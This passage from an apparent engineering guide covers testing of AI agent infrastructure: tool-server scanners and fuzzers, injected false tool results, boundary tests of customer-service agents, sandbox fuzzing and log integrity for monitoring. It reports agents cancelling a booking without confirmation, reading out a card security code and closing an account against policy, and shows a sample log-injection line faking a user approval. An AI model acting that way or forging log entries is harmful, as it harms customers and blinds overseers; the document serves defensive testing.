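Cisco's scanner agreed with the fuzzer ToFu hardly more often than chance would predict. Some of the scanner's rules look for words in tool descriptions that suggest a powerful tool, but those words don't show whether the code checks its inputs. On a server for Google Workspace, CodeQL raised 59 alerts, about matters such as sensitive values in logs, and ToFu raised none. ToFu could barely test the server without a Google account, so when a fuzzer reports no problems, the reason may be only that it couldn't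 log in.

Some disagreements were about what counts as a fault. In this comparison, VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed exploits on 11 servers, and ToFu reported nothing on four of them. On all four, the tool was designed to run code that the caller supplies. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools from their definition of a vulnerability, so these four exploits count as false alarms, and their record of having none did not hold here.

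Scanners also miss servers that are malicious by design. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with manipulated tool descriptions.

### Tool descriptions that mislead an agent

A tool can handle every argument safely and still be unusable because its description is wrong. If a weather tool's description lists a city as the argument but its code requires a postal code, the agent will send "Paris" and get an error or, worse, the weather for another place. The description should state the required format, and the tool should reject anything else with an error message that gives the format.

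ToolFuzz, the analyzer in the table above, searches for such problems. A language model reads the tool's documentation and writes requests that a user might make. An agent tries to fulfill them, and ToolFuzz reports calls that raise errors and answers that a second model judges wrong or inconsistent. According to *PALADIN* (2025), ToolFuzz found more than 20 times as many specification failures as methods based on prompting alone, across 32 LangChain tools and 35 custom tools.

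Errors are much easier to verify than wrong answers. Ananto and colleagues report that ToolFuzz's developers found 46% of its wrong-answer reports to be false. On the 273 MCP servers, ToolFuzz reported errors in 200 tools and wrong answers in 114, and nobody checked the wrong-answer reports by hand.

A confirmed wrong answer can have several causes. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, separates limitations of the tool itself, gaps in its API, gaps in the wrapper that connects it to the agent, and mistakes by the agent in using the tool or interpreting its result. The test requests contained exact database identifiers instead of ambiguous gene names, so the failures did not come from unclear questions.

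### Failed calls and false results

The remaining experiments keep the agent and corrupt what it receives. The tester puts a layer between the harness and the tool that can delay, change or replace any result. What counts as a valid response depends on the fault:

| What the agent receives | Valid behavior |
|---|---|
| An error | Correct the arguments, try another method, or tell the user that the call failed |
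| A timeout on a request for information | Retry a limited number of times, then report the failure |
| A timeout on a change, such as a payment | Find out whether the change took effect before trying again |
| A malformed or cut-off result | Treat the call as failed and do not invent the missing part |
| A success message that the stored record contradicts | Correct any false statement and try to repair the change |

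The agent can respond properly to an error only if the error flag reaches it, and some API translators drop that flag. A tester can detect an invented result by comparing the agent's final message with the harness's record of calls. If the agent reports a price and no tool returned one, the agent made it up or took it from somewhere else. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures a related failure, in which the agent claims a tool's result without calling any tool.

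*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent fault-injection benchmarks, including AgentChaos, which corrupts the replies an agent gets from the model's API, and ToolBench-X, which measures recovery from conflicting sources and from problems in a tool's specification, execution and output. He, Dong and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the result looks normal but is false. They injected four kinds of false information into simulated airline and retail customer service and made 1,191 runs with five models. The table covers the first run of each case in their main analysis.

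| False information | What could contradict it | Runs in which the agent relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A return flight dated too early | The outbound flight in the same result | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same result | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record | 47 of 58 |
| A booking change that never took effect, reported as successful | A new look at the booking | 101 of 141 |

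In 57 of the 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged booking. In 27 it saw the booking only after it had relied on the false report, and in 17 it had seen the booking beforehand. The figure of 101 out of 141 is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore evidence. If an agent sees no sign of trouble and passes on a tool's success message, it is using the tool as documented, and the tool is at fault. Still, an agent can protect the user from such a tool by reading the record back after an important change.

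Models differed sharply in whether they checked the booking before relying on the reported change. GPT-5.6 Luna checked in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked and accepted the report in all 30. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, removing an interface cue to reread the booking cut the number of runs in which the model did so from 61 to 18, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

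He and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: whether the agent avoids the error, whether it later stops asserting it, and whether it repairs the consequences. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the booking too late, it no longer endorsed the false report by the end, though this would not have helped a customer who had already left the conversation. In 14 of the 17 runs where it had seen the booking beforehand, it still endorsed the report at the end.

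Automated scoring does not yet reliably identify when an agent first relies on false information. Language models that judged the transcripts could often tell that an agent had done so, but they found the exact step only about half the time, even when given a description of the injected fault.

### Boundary tests from a map of the conversation

Some agent faults appear only partway through a conversation. A booking agent should ask for confirmation before it cancels a flight, but a tester can check this only after identifying a customer and choosing a reservation. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, call such a checkpoint a workflow boundary. Their tool, AgentEval, finds boundaries through the chat interface alone:

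1. It holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with the agent.
2. A language model gives each of the agent's replies a short label, such as "request confirmation". Replies that differ only in wording get the same label.
3. The labels become the points of a graph, and a line joins two points whenever one reply followed the other. Each line records what the user did in between.
4. For each point, a model writes tests that repeat the conversation up to there and then change one user action, for instance by withdrawing a request or leaving out a required detail.
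5. A separate model reads the resulting conversation and decides whether the agent behaved correctly.

Lin and colleagues tried this on simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking agents. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, AgentEval covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries. When a model wrote the tests from the exploratory conversations without the graph, they covered 9.6 fewer boundaries for the airline agent. For the telecom agent they covered 0.6 fewer, which is well within the variation between repetitions.

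The faults were serious. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking as soon as the customer gave a reason, without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message. The banking agent received wrong card details from a caller and read out the correct ones, including the security code. In another test, it closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the mail, although its search had just returned the rule against doing so. In each case, the agent should have stopped and asked, or refused. A developer could also enforce some of these rules in the tool, so that a cancellation fails without a recorded confirmation, whatever the model writes.

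AgentEval's verdicts need checking. Across five repetitions, its judge and a second model with access to the agent's code and tool calls both labelled the same 81 boundary-test runs as agent failures. Lin and colleagues confirmed only 43 of these by hand. The reported false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% depend on the second model's labels, so the true rates are probably higher.

Lin and colleagues also planted faults in the agents. The tests caught an average of 28 of 32 agents with an altered policy rule, but only 17 of 29 with a tool that returned or stored wrong data. Some faults were missed because the agent recovered well from them. The retail agent often worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation, and sometimes it noticed a wrong result and transferred the customer to a person, as its policy required.

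A judge that reads only the conversation also cannot detect a tool that changes a refund amount in the database while the agent's reply stays the same. A tester with database access can catch this by comparing how the records changed during each test with the changes the user requested.

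## Experiments on sandboxes and the drivers beneath them

Many agents have a tool that runs any code the model writes. A schema does little to restrict the tool, because almost any program is valid input, so the harness runs the code in a sandbox. Testers need to know whether the sandbox's boundary holds when the code inside makes unusual requests, and whether the harness can handle code that fills a disk or never finishes.

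### Four kinds of boundary

A program gets files, memory and network access by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles those requests.

| Sandbox | What answers the code's requests | What the code can send unusual inputs to |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own kernel, with restrictions | The host kernel's system calls |
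| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program that does the kernel's job | That program's system calls |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | A second kernel inside the virtual machine | Virtual devices, and the hypervisor that runs the machine |
| WebAssembly runtime, such as Wasmtime | Functions that the host program provides | Those functions, and the compiler that translates the code |

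A container's restrictions limit what the code inside can request, but the code still calls the one kernel that serves the whole machine, as gVisor's introduction to its security explains. gVisor, which Google published, puts a program called the Sentry between the code and that kernel. The Sentry has its own implementation of every system call it supports, and gVisor's *Security Model* states that the Sentry passes none of them straight to the host. The Sentry itself can make only a short list of host calls.

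In a virtual machine, system calls go to the machine's own kernel. Blaxel's *Running RL agents in secure sandboxes* puts Firecracker's memory overhead at under 5 MiB per machine and quotes the assumption in its design document that all code inside is malicious. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime compiles to machine code, which should access only the program's own memory.

According to gVisor's documentation, a virtual machine is not necessarily the safer choice, because the code that imitates a hardware device can be more complex than a simple system call, and a bug in it carries the same risk. Safety depends on the particular code behind each interface, and a fuzzer tests that code.

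### System-call fuzzing with syzkaller

Random numbers make poor system calls, for the same reason that random bytes make poor JSON. A call to read a file does nothing useful unless an earlier call has opened one. syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer for kernels, therefore works from typed descriptions of the calls. Zou, Pu and colleagues, in *StepStone*, list what a description contains:

- the calls, with their arguments and return values;
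- resources, which are values that one call produces and another needs, such as a file handle;
- flags, which are the permitted values of a setting;
- structures, which give the layout of larger pieces of data.

In their example, the first call opens a network socket, and its third argument must be zero. The second call takes that socket and a command from a list, and looks up a network interface by name. A generator without the description would have to guess the zero, the command number and the link between the two calls.

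The documentation of syzkaller describes how the fuzzer uses these descriptions:

1. A manager on a stable machine starts several virtual machines that run the kernel under test.
2. It generates a short program of system calls, or mutates an earlier one.
3. A small process inside a virtual machine runs the program and reports errors and coverage.
4. If the program reached new code, the manager keeps it for further mutation.
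5. If the kernel crashes, the manager saves the log and restarts the machine.

One bug can crash a kernel thousands of times, so syzkaller extracts a short description from each crash report and groups crashes with the same description. It then uses four virtual machines by default to reproduce a crash and reduce the program that caused it, which takes from a few minutes to an hour. Crashes that leave no report get one of three labels, depending on whether the machine produces no output, loses its connection, or seems to be working but runs no test programs. These crashes often mean the kernel has locked up, but sometimes the cause is a bug in syzkaller.

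syzbot, Google's service for running syzkaller continuously, has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Syzbot BoF (2025)*. The median time to discover a bug was 51 days, and a quarter took 291 days or more, as Nogikh (2025), in *syzbot ci*, reports. A weekend of fuzzing without a crash is therefore weak evidence about a new kernel version.

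### How developers fuzz gVisor and KVM

gVisor's developers fuzz the Sentry continuously. Because it imitates Linux, syzkaller can reuse its Linux descriptions and needs only a special type of virtual machine, as syzkaller's *gVisor* page explains. The public dashboard of syzkaller has entries for data races, locking errors and stuck tasks in gVisor. Its list of reports closed as invalid also includes failed builds and sandboxes that never started, so a raw count of reports would overstate the number of faults in the boundary.

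Companies that modify gVisor need to test their changes, but an ordinary fuzzer may take hours to reach the changed lines. *G-Fuzz* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a directed fuzzer for this purpose. Before the run, it calculates how many steps separate each piece of code from the target, then prioritizes inputs that come closest. An existing tool needed more than 16 hours on average to calculate these distances for gVisor. G-Fuzz saves time by ignoring code that cannot lead to the target.

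G-Fuzz also infers which system calls are relevant. It uses them with probability p = 0.9 − 0.8t/T, where t is the time elapsed and T is the length of the run, so it relies on them less the longer it runs without reaching the target. Because the shortest route may be a dead end, the fuzzer stops favoring inputs close to the target and explores more widely if it finds no new path towards the target for five minutes. It switches back after ten minutes without any new path.

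Li and colleagues tested how quickly G-Fuzz and syzkaller reached 59 known places in the code, repeating each experiment 20 times. G-Fuzz reached 58 of them faster, although a few of the differences could be due to chance. For one patch, it reached the changed code in about four minutes on average, while syzkaller took almost seven hours. Reaching known code is different from finding new bugs, but Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, also used G-Fuzz to find several vulnerabilities in its own version of gVisor.

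The syzbot team also fuzzes KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Random processor instructions tend to break the guest before they test anything interesting. Nogikh and colleagues describe a fixed library, SYZOS, that runs inside the guest and interprets commands. The fuzzer mutates the commands' parameters but leaves the library's logic intact. They report wider coverage of features, such as virtual machines inside virtual machines, but give no separate count of KVM bugs. KVM is only part of the sandbox boundary. A program such as Firecracker supplies the virtual disk and network card, which need to be tested separately with malformed requests.

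### What fuzzing missed in Wasmtime

The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) shows that a well-tested sandbox can still have vulnerabilities. Wasmtime's developers write it in Rust, require continuous fuzzing of all its main features where applicable, and have mathematically verified part of a compiler. Over three weeks, language-model agents read the code, tried to reproduce suspected faults, and found 11 vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

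Six of the 11 faults were in Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and Winch. Neither of the two critical faults affected Cranelift on x86-64 processors, the combination that receives the most scrutiny. One affected Cranelift on aarch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture, which was not continuously fuzzed because Google's OSS-Fuzz, the service Wasmtime relies on, has no ARM machines. The developers do not know whether fuzzing there would have found the fault. Verification had missed it because the mathematical model was older than the code. After the developers updated the model, verification detected the fault.

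Three more faults involved strings passed between WebAssembly components. A fuzzer already checked that valid strings arrived correctly, but none tested invalid strings. The Bytecode Alliance says a fuzzer that did could conceivably have found all three faults. It also wants to check more often that invalid programs stop with the required error, which it has found much harder than checking valid programs.

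The search does not prove that language models generally find more bugs than fuzzers, because the developers did not run the two methods on the same code with equal effort. The agents also found fewer new vulnerabilities after the first week and none after the second.

Other Wasmtime faults came from extreme values. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* describes a request for a table (a WebAssembly data structure) so large that it made a calculation overflow. Wasmtime detected the overflow and crashed. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260423100* (2026) describes a fault triggered by a set of web headers with too many fields. Both faults resemble vLLM's missing limit on the number of completions, and a tester can look for them with the same boundary values.

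### Comparing a sandbox with ordinary Linux

A sandbox can be secure and still return wrong results to programs, which may lead an agent to try to fix code that was never broken. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) used differential testing to look for such faults. They ran 74,379 software tasks both in ordinary containers and in gVisor, and investigated tasks that failed only in gVisor. A language model read the logs and source code and proposed a cause for each failure.

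| Environment | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 86.78% |
| gVisor before the fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor after the fixes | 86.91% |

About 13% of the tasks failed even in an ordinary container, so a tester who had run them only in gVisor could have blamed it for those failures. One task failed about a third of the time in any environment, because it passed only if another test had run first. If such a task is run once in each environment, the probability that it passes on Linux and fails in gVisor is 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%. Repeated runs in both environments can expose these false alarms.

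The nearly equal totals also include differences in both directions. After the fixes, gVisor passed about 186 more tasks than ordinary containers on four of the ten datasets and about 90 fewer on three others. The figures support the conclusion that gVisor rarely changes a result on this workload, but they do not show that it behaves exactly like Linux.

Some faults were obvious, such as a missing system call for copying data between files, which made 16 parts of one test fail with a clear message. Another could have gone unnoticed. Programs use the call `poll` to wait for activity on files and connections, and gVisor changed a field in the program's data that Linux leaves unchanged. As a result, tmux, which keeps terminal sessions open, repeatedly checked a closed connection and used 96.6% of a processor core, compared with almost none in an ordinary container. Tan and colleagues noticed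 only because processor use across the cluster was unusually high, so testers should compare resource use as well as results.

gVisor was also slower at system calls, which made existing timing bugs more visible. A build of the Thunderbird email app often failed in gVisor because one task deleted a folder while another was writing to it. In an ordinary container, the same build failed in five of seven runs.

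### StepStone and GPU drivers

Code that trains or runs models usually needs a graphics processor, and the sandbox must then give it access to the vendor's driver. Part of that driver runs in the kernel, which an ordinary container shares with the host, so a driver crash can affect everything on the machine.

Zou and colleagues put NVIDIA's driver at 1.25 million lines of code, AMD's at about 250,000 and the one for Arm's Mali chips at about 90,000. Much of this code is reached through `ioctl`, a system call that takes a command number and data whose layout depends on the command. Earlier tools tried to work out the commands and layouts from the source code. SyzDescribe, which uses static analysis, recovered no commands from AMD's driver because that driver looks them up in a table. KernelGPT uses a language model, and its descriptions of NVIDIA's driver lacked more than 60 structures and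 type definitions.

StepStone, a fuzzer by Zou and colleagues, tests the driver indirectly. Application programmers normally reach the driver through libraries such as CUDA, NVIDIA's library for general computation, which has more than 400 documented functions. StepStone fuzzes those functions, and the library then makes the driver calls, but StepStone still collects coverage from the driver.

The first design gave a language model the documentation for groups of functions and asked for syzkaller descriptions. The results were unusable, with missing structures, wrong types and syntax errors. The final version handles one function at a time:

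1. An ordinary program reads the function's arguments and data types from the library's header files.
2. A language model searches the documentation for the permitted values of each flag.
3. Another looks for dependencies, such as a memory address that must come from a particular allocation function.
4. A third model combines this information by filling in a JSON form.
5. An ordinary program translates the form into syzkaller's language and adds the result to a growing table.

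The second step matters for flags, for example. The CUDA function `cuStreamWaitEvent` declares its flags as a 32-bit integer, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, but the documentation lists only two. StepStone deliberately does not restrict sizes in the same way, because an invalid size may expose a missing check, whereas a driver typically rejects an invalid flag at once.

Descriptions for all four libraries cost about $1,200, or $1.30 per function. About one function in ten still had an error that a person had to correct, which usually took minutes. In a later check of 50 functions per library, between 3.6% and 6.1% had a wrong data type, depending on the library.

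Zou and colleagues assigned each NVIDIA and AMD card to a virtual machine so that a kernel crash would not stop the fuzzer. They tested Mali GPUs on Pixel 6 phones. Each comparison lasted 24 hours.

| Driver | StepStone's coverage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | About 4 times | SyzDescribe and hand-written descriptions |
| AMD | About twice | KernelGPT and hand-written descriptions |
| Mali | About twice the best alternative | All three |

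Zou and colleagues also claim the fourfold advantage over KernelGPT on NVIDIA's driver, but KernelGPT's descriptions did not compile, so that comparison never took place. The hand-written descriptions came from an earlier GPU fuzzer that can also replay recorded driver states. The researchers left out replay to isolate the effect of the descriptions, so the table does not compare complete tools.

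A separate test with CUDA measured how much the searches for flag values and dependencies each contributed. Without either search, StepStone covered slightly more than 15,000 blocks of driver code in 24 hours. Adding the dependency search raised this to about 20,000, and adding both raised it to about 25,000. The full version passed 15,000 in about an hour. The flag search alone helped more than the dependency search alone, probably because far more arguments need flag values.

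In week-long runs on each vendor's driver, StepStone found 11 previously unknown bugs, all in NVIDIA's. The paper lists seven under CUDA and four under Vulkan, a graphics library, but elsewhere gives the counts as eight and three. Four bugs used memory after the driver had freed it, one read memory outside its permitted range, three were other kinds of invalid memory access, and three triggered internal warnings. NVIDIA was reviewing the reports when the paper appeared, and some of the bugs had received CVE identifiers.

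The result does not mean that AMD's driver is safer. The NVIDIA tests ran on a server with eight graphics cards and the AMD tests on a desktop with one, and NVIDIA's driver has five times as much code. StepStone can also miss bugs if the library rejects an unusual value before the driver receives it. Code in a sandbox may be able to call the driver without the library, so testers still need to fuzz the system calls directly, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

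The libraries can be faulty too. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) presents a fuzzer for programs that run partly on the graphics processor. Tested on 14 CUDA programs, the fuzzer found 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries.

### Endless output, full disks and lost connections

Most code that breaks a sandbox session is ordinary code with a mistake in it. The tests below need no fuzzer, and a team can run them whenever it changes the harness or the sandbox.

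| Condition | Test | Valid behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Endless output | A program that prints the same line forever | The harness keeps a limited amount, marks it as cut off and stops the program at the time limit |
| Full disk | Writes beyond a small storage quota | The program gets a "no space" error, and other sandboxes can still write |
| Leftover processes | A command that starts a background process and exits | The process ends with the session, or the harness reports that it is still running |
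| Odd file names | Names with line breaks, a leading dash or invalid Unicode | The harness lists, reads and deletes exactly the right file |
| Clock changes | A jump of an hour in either direction | Time limits keep their length, and the host's clock does not change |
| Lost connection | A break before, during and after a command | The harness finds out whether the command ran before it tries again |

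A harness that stores all of a program's output can run out of memory if the program prints too much. If the harness instead stops reading at a limit, the channel fills up and the program blocks on its next write, so a program that would have finished appears to hang. The harness should keep reading and discard the excess.

When testing with a full disk, the tester should check the files as well as the error message. If the harness saves an edited file by overwriting the old one, a failed write can leave an incomplete file. Writing a new copy and then replacing the old file with it avoids this.

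Whether processes keep running after a session ends can depend on small details of the kernel. When a terminal closes, Linux sends a hang-up signal to the programs running in its foreground, and most of them exit. Tan and colleagues found that gVisor did not send this signal. A tester can compare the number of processes, the number of open files and memory use before and after a session, and repeat the session a few hundred times to make a slow leak visible.

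*NitroBox* reports that creating, running and resetting containers takes up a significant part of the time agents spend practicing tasks during training, which gives operators a reason to reuse sandboxes. Reuse can leave data behind. One of the 11 Wasmtime faults, which the developers rated as low severity, leaked data between program instances that shared a memory pool. A tester can check for such leaks by writing a distinctive marker in one session and searching for it in the next session's files and newly allocated memory.

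Linux permits any byte in a file name except a slash and a null. A harness that reads file names one per line will therefore treat a name containing a line break as two files, and a command may treat a name that starts with a dash as an option. The tester creates such files next to ordinary ones, has the harness delete one, and checks that only that file is gone.

Clocks can change without any action by the program. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* can hibernate a virtual machine with its memory, and the time of day may jump by hours when the machine wakes. A harness should measure time limits with a clock that only counts forward, and a tester should check whether paused time counts towards the limit. In gVisor, a program that sets the system time changes only the sandbox's virtual clock. Testers should also check whether copies of a hibernated machine generate the same supposedly unique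 identifiers, which could happen because the copies start with identical memory.

The connection matters because the harness and the sandbox often run on different machines. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, describes a design for training in which a trusted process sends each command to a separate gVisor container. If the connection breaks after the command has run but before the reply arrives, a simple retry runs the command twice. A tester can detect this with a command that adds one line to a file. After the connection returns, the file should have one line if the harness reports success and none if it reports that the command never ran. The harness can pass this test by giving each command an identifier that the sandbox records.

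### Faults in the boundary and faults in its settings

Fuzzing the Sentry can find calls that it mishandles, but it can't show that an operator forgot to set a memory limit, because every call still works as the developers intended. gVisor leaves resource limits to the host, and its developers recommend that operators set network rules for each container. A sandbox with a flawless boundary can therefore still exhaust the host's memory or reach an internal database if its settings allow it.

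Testers check a sandbox's settings against the operator's own policy. They write down what the sandbox should be able to read, contact and use, compare this with the settings on the running host, and then try one harmless action on each side of every limit. For example, a request to a permitted address should succeed, and one to a forbidden test address should fail. These checks should be part of every deployment because a change to a configuration file can remove a limit without altering any sandbox code.

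Defaults fall between the two categories. An advisory in the Nixpkgs security tracker concerns behavior that a malicious program could trigger in Wasmtime. All versions had settings that could prevent it, but only version 42 and later gave them protective values by default. A fuzzer that ran with carefully chosen limits would have missed the problem. Testers should therefore fuzz both the configuration that operators deploy and the default one.

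## Experiments on logging and monitoring

When a sandbox, tool server or gateway fails, engineers usually turn to the log to find out why, so a fault in the log can hide faults in these components. Many monitors also read the log, and they cannot flag an action missing from it. Testers therefore check log integrity, which means that nobody has altered the recorded entries, and log completeness, which means that the log contains every event it should. Even a log with both properties may not explain a failure. For example, SGLang's log showed only normal work until the crash that GRIEF triggered.

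### From an event to a stored entry

When an agent runs a command, the harness creates an event that contains the command, its output, the time and an identifier. Serialization converts the event to text or bytes, and a buffer in memory holds it until the harness can send it to a collector. The collector is a program that gathers events from many machines and writes them to storage, where a person or a monitor can read them.

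| Stage | Faults to inject | Valid behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Serialization | Line breaks, control characters, invalid Unicode or a huge output inside one event | One event remains one entry, with a mark wherever the harness shortened it |
| Buffer | Events that arrive faster than the harness can send them, or a sudden stop | The harness waits, or drops events and records how many |
| Transport | A collector that is down, or a lost acknowledgement | The harness keeps the events and resends them, and the collector discards repeats |
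| Storage | Several writers at once, or a full disk | Every entry is whole, and a failed write raises an alarm |
| Reading | A damaged entry, or one in an older format | The reader reports the entry and continues |

Many logs put each event on its own line. If a tool's output contains a line break, the event takes up two lines, and the second can look like a separate entry. For example, if a program prints an ordinary sentence, a line break, and then `2026-12-01 10:04 user approved deletion`, the log appears to record an approval that never happened. Engineers call this log injection, and it can be accidental or deliberate. Agent logs are especially prone to it because they contain so much text from files, web pages and models.

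Logging in JSON keeps a line break from splitting an entry, because a serializer writes a line break inside a string as `\n`. The problem returns if a later program converts `\n` back into a real line break for display. Control characters can also mislead a reader without changing the number of lines. Some move a terminal's cursor, so that later text covers earlier text on the screen even though the stored bytes are correct. The tester should send one event full of line breaks and control characters and check that it is still one entry in every program that displays, converts or searches the log.

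Null characters crashed both programs writing the researchers' log during the largest experiment on agent records, described in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). One agent's record contained 4.5 million escape codes for the null character.

Serialization can also cause false alarms. Two programs may write the same JSON object with its fields in a different order, or the same number in a different style. Checksums calculated over the two texts will then differ, so an unaltered entry can appear altered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem with a binary format that allows only one way to write each event. Testers can check for the problem by writing entries in one program, including some with long decimals and accented letters, and verifying them in another.

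When long text is shortened, a log can show more or less than the model received. In some of the runs that Dai and colleagues recorded, the coding agent Cline cut long tool outputs at 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its record, so a reader would assume that the model had seen information it never received. In six of 28 later runs, Cline's record held a shortened version of a long file, although Cline had sent the model more of it. The log needs to show what the model received, how long the original was, and where any text was cut.

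When its log buffer is full, a harness can either wait for space or drop events. If it waits, a slow collector slows the agent, and a failed one can stop it altogether. Dropping events leaves gaps in the log, which can be acceptable for routine details if the log includes a count of the missing events. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists floods of events among the problems that its own logging design leaves open. Buffers can also lose events when a run stops suddenly. The last item in a record is often the one investigators need most, and Dai and colleagues found 14 cases in which it was missing because the run had crashed or reached its time limit.

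If the collector stores an event but its acknowledgement gets lost, the harness will send the event again. An identifier in each event lets the collector detect the repeat. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, submitted one signed approval record 1,000 times. The system accepted all 1,000 copies when it checked only their age, and one when it also checked for repeated identifiers. Comparing event contents is a poor substitute, because an agent can run the same command twice and get the same output. Dai and colleagues' log writer merged tool results with identical content. A stricter comparison that needed a separate row for each event wrongly flagged 21 of 28 intact Cline records. Rebuilding the rows without the merging reduced the false flags to seven.

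Events from different machines can arrive in the wrong order, and sorting them by time works only if the clocks agree. Fernandez's system rejects any record whose time differs from the verifier's clock by more than 300 seconds. In tests with 1,000 records at each offset, it accepted every record that was 299 seconds off and rejected every one that was 301 seconds off. In such a system, a machine whose clock is six minutes off would have all its valid records rejected. Testers should shift one machine's clock and check that someone notices the error.

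Programs that write to the same file can overwrite or interrupt one another's entries. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that 9.66% of entries were lost with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. No entries were lost once each writer locked the file and forced every entry to disk. In Fernandez's test, 16 writers with a lock stored all 800 of their entries.

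The program that reads the logs needs its own tests. Jing's program skipped damaged lines without a warning until a separate check began to count them. Dai and colleagues' script reported between 7 and 36 messages missing from each of 28 intact records of the coding agent opencode. Opencode keeps its record in a database, and a text export of that database had escaped every message twice, so the script could not recognize the messages.

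### A reconciliation test with 10,000 events

A reconciliation test checks all these stages together by comparing what went into a log with what came out. One version works as follows:

1. Twenty programs each send 500 events. Every event carries the program's number, a sequence number from 1 to 500, and a checksum of its content. Some contain line breaks, emoji or very long text.
2. Each program also keeps a list of what it sent and which events the collector acknowledged. The list is on a disk that the logging system does not use.
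3. During the run, the tester stops the collector for 30 seconds, fills its disk, and kills and restarts one of the programs.
4. The tester then removes the faults, waits for the buffers to empty, and reads the log with the program that investigators would use.
5. A script compares the log with the lists.

Suppose the script reports these results:

| Result | Number | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
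| Readable entries | 10,000 | All entries in the log |
| Distinct events found | 9,940 | Program and sequence numbers that match a list |
| Missing events | 60 | On a list but not in the log |
| Repeated entries | 57 | Second and later copies |
| Unknown entries | 3 | In the log but on no list |
| Altered events | 12 | Content that does not match the checksum |
| Misordered events | 41 | First copies with a lower sequence number than an earlier entry from the same program |

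The log contains exactly 10,000 entries, so a tester who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong. The script checks order only within each program, because the twenty programs run independently and there is no single correct order between them.

A lost event is more serious if the collector had acknowledged it. If the collector never acknowledged 52 of the 60 missing events, the sending programs at least had a reason to resend them or report a problem. The other eight are worse because the logging system reported success and then lost them, perhaps because the collector sends its acknowledgement before the entry is on disk. A block of consecutive numbers missing from every program suggests that the outage caused the losses, while scattered single losses suggest that writers overwrote one another. The three unknown entries may be fragments of events split by a line break.

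A logging system that records all 10,000 test events may still lose about three in every 10,000. If it loses each event independently with probability p, all 10,000 survive with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 0.0003. At that rate, a service with ten million events a day would lose 3,000 of them daily. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so repeating the test with many different faults is more informative than sending more events in one run.

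The test covers only events that a program sends to the logging system, so it cannot reveal an event that the harness never tries to record.

### Agent records compared with an independent witness

To find such events, Dai and colleagues kept a second record of each run outside the harness. They ran five harnesses (Aider, Cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on 14 coding tasks with models from several companies. A proxy between the harness and the model stored every request and reply, and another program recorded every process that started and every file that changed. They call the combined record a ledger.

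They then split each harness's record into items, each a piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. A script searched the record for each item in the ledger to find omissions, then searched the ledger for each item in the record to find additions and changes. A short list exempted text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

Of 395 unaltered records, 33 could mislead a reader. The paper's main text gives the total as 365 because it leaves out the 30 records from Claude Haiku 4.5 runs, none of which was misleading.

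| Model | Records | Misleading records | Misleading SWE-agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 140 | 4 | 4 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 141 | 14 | 12 of 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 15 | 15 of 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 of 6 |

SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33 misleading records, mostly because of one fault. It accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. Of these, 21 were parallel calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two were missing for unknown reasons. The other two misleading records came from Aider and omitted a summary that the model had written.

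Only one finding in this group involved the wrong speaker. SWE-agent had stored its own timeout message as if the model had written it. In the other 61, the harness had dropped model output. The total of 33 is a slight undercount, because the script's thresholds missed four more GPT-5.5 records that lacked a tool call.

SWE-agent discarded the refused calls, so the record can still be accurate about which actions took place, but it is wrong about what the model tried to do. The model's next reply is also hard to interpret, because it responds to an error message that the reader cannot see. The table suggests that the same harness can keep nearly complete records with one model and poor ones with another, depending on how often the model sends parallel calls. Teams should therefore repeat their logging tests when they change the model.

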